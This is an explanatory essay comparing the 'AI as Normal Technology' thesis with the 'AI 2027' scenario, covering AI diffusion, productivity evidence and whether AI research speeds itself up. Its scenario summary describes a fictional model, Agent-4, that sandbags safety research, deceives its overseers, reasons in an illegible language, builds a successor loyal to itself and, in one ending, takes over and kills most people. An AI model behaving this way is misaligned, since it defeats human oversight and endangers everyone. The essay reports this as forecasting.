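# "AI as Normal Technology" and the case against a fast, secret AI takeoff

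## The two 2025 texts and what each predicts

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence, however capable it becomes, will change society over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did. On this view, the pace depends on how quickly people and institutions adopt AI, and they stay in charge. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton University, named the view in a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. Two weeks earlier, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project had released *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It is a month-by-month story in which one company automates its own research, mostly out of public view, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have compared the two texts ever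 since.

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Kapoor, directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The two had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about inflated claims for AI.

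The two sides share a vocabulary but don't always use it the same way. People use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) loosely, often to mean a single system that can do all economically valuable work. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two teams wrote together, therefore adopted *strong AGI* for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks; Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a fast one takes months or a few years. In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. RSI might drive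 a takeoff, and some expect it to cause an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in capability.

*Deployment* means making a system available for use, either to the public or only inside the company that built it. *Diffusion* is the social process by which people and organisations take up a technology and reorganise around it. A company can deploy a new chatbot to hundreds of millions of people overnight. If law firms then restructure their work around it, that is part of diffusion.

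### How the scenario runs

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds AIs that are good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. Agent-1, which the company starts using in early 2026, makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. OpenBrain then trains Agent-2 on machine-written data, recordings of people doing long tasks, and a growing stock of practice problems. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, one of which lets the model reason in strings of numbers that humans can't read, instead of in English. By June 2027 most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully. By September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed.

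"AI 2027" uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to track how much AIs speed up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which supply about half of AI progress. The other half comes from added computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The AI workforce grows much faster than the multiplier. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold, but its multiplier is just 4 because experiments still need scarce chips and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

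The table sets the multipliers in *AI 2027* beside its account of who knows what.

| Date in the story | Multiplier | Newest model | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 | OpenBrain first, then the public, once competitors have matched the previous model |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 | The immediate team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies |
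| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 | OpenBrain insiders; by May the President and his advisers have seen an early version |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-3, improving | The same circle; in July the public gets a weaker version, Agent-3-mini |
| August 2027 | 25 | Agent-3, improving | The White House grasps the pace; close intelligence allies get limited access |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 | OpenBrain insiders; the public learns of it in October, from a leak |

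Secrecy in the scenario is uneven. OpenBrain briefs the US government on Agent-2 in February 2027, and China steals the model the same month. Britain gets less access than China. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the agreement doesn't cover models kept in-house. New security clearances also push out some staff sympathetic to AI safety, who are feared as potential whistleblowers.

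Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals other than the ones OpenBrain specified. The evidence is circumstantial. When monitors add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, which suggests the unaltered model was deliberately underperforming. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but company leaders hesitate because the leading Chinese developer is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to control the project more closely.

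In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4, and the ending depends on which side wins. In the race ending, the majority votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor wins the trust of politicians and generals, and in mid-2030 a later system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to stop and reassess. Several dozen outside experts join the safety team, catch Agent-4 lying, and replace it with models that reason in legible English. The President gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of five trailing US companies. An enlarged committee, with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials including the President, directs the superintelligence that arrives in April 2028. One of the authors told Lawfare that the committee "ends up in control", but the authors leave open whether it later gives up that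 power.

*AI 2027* presents all this as a fairly tentative forecast and endorses neither ending. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later, and they thought the progress it describes for that year could be up to five times slower or faster. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when any particular one is unlikely.

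### The essay's thesis

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the sentence "AI is normal technology" in three senses. As a description, it means that present-day AI is a tool and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful. As a prediction, it means that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, with large economic and social effects arriving over decades. As a prescription, it means that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

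The argument has four parts. In Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use one) and diffusion. They find a speed limit at each stage. In Part II, they describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which a growing share of human work consists of specifying tasks for AI systems and overseeing them. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can still prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

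Part III covers the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and slower systemic harms such as inequality and the erosion of the free press. "AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of these, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In Part IV, it recommends *resilience*, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and respond to harm from any source, and rejects *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who may build or hold powerful AI.

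Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so their essay offers no counterargument to *AI 2027* on military adoption. Yet in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, Kokotajlo's team names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most in its *AI 2027* scenario, along with the AI companies and the government.

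"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly rejects a fast takeoff, so its authors see no use in describing a world beyond the one in Part II. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They allow that recursive self-improvement in AI *methods* may be possible, but expect automation to increase gradually rather than cross a sudden threshold. Their main claim is that even an unlimited speedup in methods would affect society only gradually, since building products and changing organisations would still take time.

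### What "normal" does not mean

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor tried to correct the many readers who took "normal" to mean "nothing to worry about". They don't mean that AI is mundane or that its effects are predictable. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. Powerful technologies surprise people, and they cite AI companions and the delusions that some call "AI psychosis" as effects of chatbots that most observers had not foreseen. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor rejected both the idea that AI is a passing fad and the idea that superintelligence is imminent.

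"AI as Normal Technology" also doesn't predict that AI progress will stall. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. Their slow timeline is for AI's impacts, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. They describe the thesis as a very weak claim, almost tautological to people who already share it.

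That makes it hard to see what could count against the thesis. "AI as Normal Technology" addresses this in a footnote, which grants that the whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement (RSI). Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues said more bluntly that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view has failed or is no longer useful.

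### Where the two texts part

Much of the disagreement is about where the bottleneck lies. The AI Futures Project places it inside the laboratory. Its members expect capability to rise quickly once AI can do AI research, and they expect companies with superintelligence to use it on the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor place the bottleneck outside the laboratory, because a system that needs real-world experience, permission or cooperation can't get them by improving its own design.

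The two sides also disagree about when risk arises. In the normal technology view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, companies and regulators many chances to intervene. In *AI 2027*, nearly everything decisive happens before the public can use the model concerned. The difference is partly a matter of wording, because OpenBrain does deploy Agent-4 internally, to do research and run the company's cybersecurity. But the reassurance in "AI as Normal Technology" depends on outsiders having some leverage when a model is deployed, and they have very little over an internal deployment. The British agreement in *AI 2027* fails for this reason.

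The two sides also disagree about whether scenarios are worth writing. Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and argues that writing a concrete scenario raises questions nobody had thought to ask and lets people check later who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other side's worldview. When Kokotajlo's team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This is consistent, but it makes their view harder to check against events. They do make two testable claims, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

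Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these are rival worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and way of reading evidence, and that anyone who mixes the two risks being inconsistent. If their own worldview is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong. The exchange over forecasting gives their conclusion some support. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have made humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human skill they had always meant what people can do with their tools, including AI, not their unaided biological ability.

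Still, the claim that there is no easy middle ground looks overstated. According to the guide, a reader can coherently accept the economic half of the argument and doubt the safety half. There is also some middle ground about the period before strong AGI, since Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until then.

### The exchanges, by date

- 11 November 2024: Kokotajlo and Narayanan discussed their differences on a podcast, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), before either text had appeared.
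- April 2025: the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, and the essay followed two weeks later.
- 4 June 2025: Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated again in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). Kapoor has also debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, on separate occasions, as the AI Futures Project notes in its rebuttal.
- July 2025: Larsen, Kapoor and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, failed to find them.
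- Summer 2025: the AI Futures Project published its rebuttal, which disputes six of the essay's theses.
- 9 September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide. They declined to answer the rebuttal point by point, saying that it mostly talked past them, and offered more moderated conversations instead.
- 12 November 2025: Kapoor and colleagues published the joint article, with eleven points of agreement. Carlini had brought the group together and written the first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others reworked it until it represented their views.

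## Why the essay expects AI to spread slowly

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be gradual because there are speed limits at each of four stages, from invention to diffusion. Narayanan renamed the stages methods, products, early adoption and adaptation in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, which he published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In his example, software engineering, models keep improving, coding agents have made the improvement usable, and programmers have moved from "vibe coding" to more careful ways of directing an agent. Adaptation would be a bigger change. For example, firms might write their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and hasn't really started, even in software.

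The argument depends least on limits to progress in AI methods, because it allows for methods to improve at any speed. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, which makes it harder for new ones to gain acceptance.

### From a method to a product

People often mistake progress in methods for progress in products, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame benchmarks for much of this. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam relies heavily on knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and much less on the practical skills lawyers need. Models that sort legal requests by area of law are easy to score, but automating court filings would change the profession far more, and filings are hard to score because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. This is a problem of *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures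 what people take it to measure. Forecasts can have the same problem. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but parity there just meant doing well on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science.

Self-driving cars are the essay's main example of a slow product stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. This took more than two decades because crashes are dangerous and developers could expand the driving only a little each round.

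Errors in booking travel do less harm than errors in driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they still do enough to slow this kind of learning. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, and firms may not want to share sensitive data with an AI company, so the learning may have to happen separately in each industry or even each firm. Some knowledge doesn't exist yet. For example, finding out whether a drug works requires testing it on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may do that.

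### From a product to reorganised work

The essay's evidence on high-stakes decisions comes from *predictive optimisation*, the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors had earlier listed about 50 applications, including criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used modern ones.

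"AI as Normal Technology" attributes the slow spread of AI mainly to safety concerns, and Epic's tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution made sense. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in the historical data it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

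"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its example of the last stage. Steam-powered factories ran on one large engine, which drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners who just replaced the steam engine with an electric one gained little. The gains came when they laid out the whole factory around the production line, which they could do because electricity can be delivered wherever a machine needs it. This required new buildings and new ways of training, hiring and managing workers. The benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until about 40 years after Edison's first generating station.

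The analogy is weak in one respect, because a capable AI might help a firm reorganise itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone draw up a new floor plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the hard part is getting people to agree. US air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. This answer works well for public agencies and regulated industries, but less well for a new company with no old routines to give up.

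### What the 2024 figures imply

In August 2024, according to a survey that the essay cites, 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours gives the same answer at both ends of the range:

- 0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 0.25
- 0.875 ÷ 3.5 = 0.25

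The estimate assumes that a worker gets about 25% more done in an hour with AI than without it. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40% of all work hours to raise the whole economy's productivity by 10%. If AI doubled what people got done in an assisted hour, 10% of hours would be enough.

The same sum shows roughly what different growth forecasts require. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted the Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman favours a forecast that US productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and he rejects the 10% a year that some in Silicon Valley hope for. At 25% per assisted hour, one extra point of growth means moving another 4% of work hours to AI every year, which seems achievable. Growth of 10% would require moving every work hour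 in the country to AI in under three years. After that, it could continue only if AI made each hour far more productive than it does now, which is roughly what people who expect a fast takeoff believe will happen.

### The case for watching the boldest users

The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a White House aide could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. News outlets reported in April 2025 that something like this may have happened, which the administration denied. The group also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in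 which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how many people use a new capability, for how long and for what, not just on whether it has been deployed. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most of the doctors who responded used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

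The 76% and the 12% differ so much that the two surveys must have used different questions or sampled different doctors. A vague question about "clinical decisions" could cover looking up a dose, so the narrower question better measures how much doctors rely on AI for diagnosis. Its result favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly.

Their other statistic is shakier. After GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025, daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. These figures come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Use among paying customers was therefore already well above the 1% figure, and automatic model selection multiplied use several times. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that this confirms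 the importance of products, but it also means that a speed limit at the product stage can disappear very quickly.

The two sides also disagree about the overall speed of adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. Two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* supports the second point, reporting that ChatGPT users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the app, up only about 6% in eight months.

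The AI Futures Project's most important objection is that its scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, not by doctors, lawyers or the average user. AI companies face little regulation, know their own tools better than anyone, and already use their latest models. The group also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

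### Whether learning has to happen in the world

Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks self-driving cars were slow to develop because AI has poor *data efficiency*, meaning that it learns little from each example, and doubts that a law of nature made slow progress inevitable. If future systems learn at least as much from an hour of driving as a teenager does, the decades-long loop shrinks.

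This is a strong objection at the product stage, although a teenager already has sixteen years' experience of the physical world. It is much weaker at the later stages. A better learner still has to wait for a clinical trial, which in Narayanan's example can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people, and still needs permission to practise medicine.

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan on whether skills learned in games, code and simulations could carry over to messier work. The magazine Asterisk published their April 2025 conversation as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra imagined an AI that practises ten million times on video games and then needs only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan said he expects much of the learning to happen inside real organisations, but agreed that successful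 transfer would count heavily against his thesis. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill mostly in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

Cotra also argued that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. The time until AI has taken over every job depends on the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law. She was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, and regulators and cautious customers don't slow down harmful uses. Her main worry was that companies would apply AI almost exclusively to AI research, so most of its effects on everyone else would arrive late and all at once. Narayanan predicted that the effects outside the companies would be gradual whatever happened inside them. But when Cotra asked him to imagine seeing AI systems inside those companies working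 at team-lead level and moving large sums of money, he said it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

### Measuring reliability

In the same conversation, Narayanan stressed the gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably. Cotra suspected the gap might close quickly once AI learned to notice its own mistakes. Narayanan thought slow improvement was more likely, though not logically required, and his group went on to measure it.

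In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the models how confident they were in their answers.

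One of the twelve metrics, consistency, shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose two agents are both 70% accurate. The first always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores a perfect 1, and a business could give it only the tasks it can do. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.16. A business that used it to handle refunds couldn't tell in advance which ones it would get wrong.

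Accuracy rose sharply over about 24 months, but by Narayanan's account reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models were better at predicting whether they would succeed and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent from one run to the next, and many still made mistakes when someone rephrased the request.

The headline figure understates progress in one respect, because most models already handled broken tools and changed formats well, so that part of the average had little room to rise. The team used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and didn't test commercial coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the six authors, so independent replication would be welcome. Still, low consistency in otherwise strong models is a plausible reason for businesses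 to hold back from using them.

Rabanser and colleagues add that reliability matters most when no human checks the output. They think coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because a programmer reviews the code first. The same reasoning applies inside an AI company, where expert staff can rerun an experiment if an agent botches it.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI use at work is growing steadily from a low base. *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp's report for the polling company Gallup, found that 10% of US employees used AI daily in August 2025 and 23% used it at least a few times a week. A year later, Gallup put the shares at 16% and 32%. If daily use keeps gaining six points a year, it will reach half of employees in about 2032. If it keeps growing by 60% a year, it will reach half in early 2029. One year of data is too little to show which pattern daily use is following.

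There is less sign of adaptation. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborate. This resembles the factory owner who put a new engine in the old building. A quarter of businesses use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

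The benefits are concentrated too. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults in summer 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved. If we take the lowest value in each group, the average reported saving is almost an hour a week per worker, or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. That is well above the top of the 2024 range.

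Little of this has reached the productivity statistics, which fits the essay's argument well. Furman guessed in July that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. By November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) could see signs of a productivity effect only "if you squint". Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending, not from AI doing useful work. The productivity effect may be small because workers overestimate the time AI saves them, or spend that time on things that don't add to output.

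Capability has moved much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional, so it addresses much of the essay's criticism of exams. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Much office work still lacks the brief and clear end product that a freelance project has. But after such a large increase, it is harder to attribute slow adoption to what the models can't do, so the essay's explanation depends more on the later stages it describes.

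### What slow diffusion would settle

So far the essay looks right about the economy, and anyone predicting mass automation within a year or two has to explain why so little has shown up in productivity. The productivity figures are weak evidence about a company that is the first to use its own model. Such a company doesn't have to sell the model to a cautious hospital or wait for a regulator. Its staff already know the tools, and many of their tasks are in code, where mistakes often do little harm and are easy to check. If AI can speed up AI research at all, the barriers in the essay's last two stages would do little to prevent that inside the company.

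Narayanan falls back on the claim that the rest of the world would still feel the effects gradually. This is reasonable for effects that depend on millions of people changing how they work, but much less convincing for a cyberattack or a decision made by a few people with a very capable system, because neither needs wide adoption. If Cotra is right that companies may keep their best AI working on research, slow diffusion could even make matters worse, because outsiders would have less experience of what that AI can do before it affected them.

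## Whether AI research could speed itself up inside one company

The case for a fast takeoff starts from a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of AI research, so the next model arrives sooner and can do a larger part. The AI Futures Project says this loop is its key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who discuss it only briefly in their essay.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's team expects automation to increase gradually, but they don't find this reassuring, because exponential growth is gradual too. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each spot is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. A fast takeoff depends on whether each gain in capability speeds up research enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

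"AI as Normal Technology" gives herding, where researchers crowd around the same ideas, as one reason to doubt that AI research could speed itself up. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Kokotajlo's team accepts that conformity could slow AI research, but says this is true of every field. The problem seems more serious for a company like OpenBrain, whose 300,000 researchers are all copies of one model.

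Computing power is another limit, and *AI 2027* already allows for it, so the two sides differ mostly over how tight the limits are. That question matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor because they concede that RSI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

In his July 2026 keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. He put coding at perhaps a third of the work. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

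1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is one third, even infinitely fast coding makes the job only 1.5 times faster, because the other two thirds take as long as before. The table is an illustration and doesn't describe any real company.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Speedup if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2 |
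| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| All of it | 10 | No limit |

Takeoff proponents expect *p* to approach 1, because they think AI will also learn to choose experiments, interpret results and set priorities. Most of the gain comes as *p* gets close to 1, so a company could automate half its research and notice little. Narayanan expects people to keep the tasks that are hard to specify, which would hold *p* below 1. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce *research taste*, the ability to judge which problems are worth pursuing.

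One weakness of the formula is that it holds the mix of work fixed. When code takes less effort to produce, researchers can run experiments they would once have skipped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

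Surveying staff doesn't settle whether AI research could speed itself up. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI let them produce about four times as much. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees, who know of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest estimates.

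### What METR found at Anthropic

Better evidence came in November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

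The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

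METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models.

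The 80% figure is the weakest part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, so it shares some of the problems of the bar exam. The evidence for the acceleration itself is stronger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. METR's tests of public models also found rapid gains in skills relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

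Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is a bigger deal than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in steps:

1. AI isn't speeding up the growth of training compute, which also drives progress. To double overall progress, better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to rise by a factor of four to nine.
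3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the factor may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. By the formula above, a factor of ten requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work. But Cotra's result depends heavily on the starting figure for how much AI has sped up overall progress. If AI had made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, and algorithms supply half of progress, then algorithmic progress would be 1.6 times as fast and labour would have risen by a factor of about 2.6.

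Since METR's report, Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research group Forethought, has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until someone has superintelligence (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A doubling rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power would block any speedup, but a shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. On balance, this favours the takeoff side, at least for the early part of the loop.

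### How the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* had spent much of the previous year moving their forecasts later. His median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

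They changed their milestones as well as their dates. A leading company has an *Automated Coder* if it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* if it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top experts at virtually everything, which makes it close to strong AGI.

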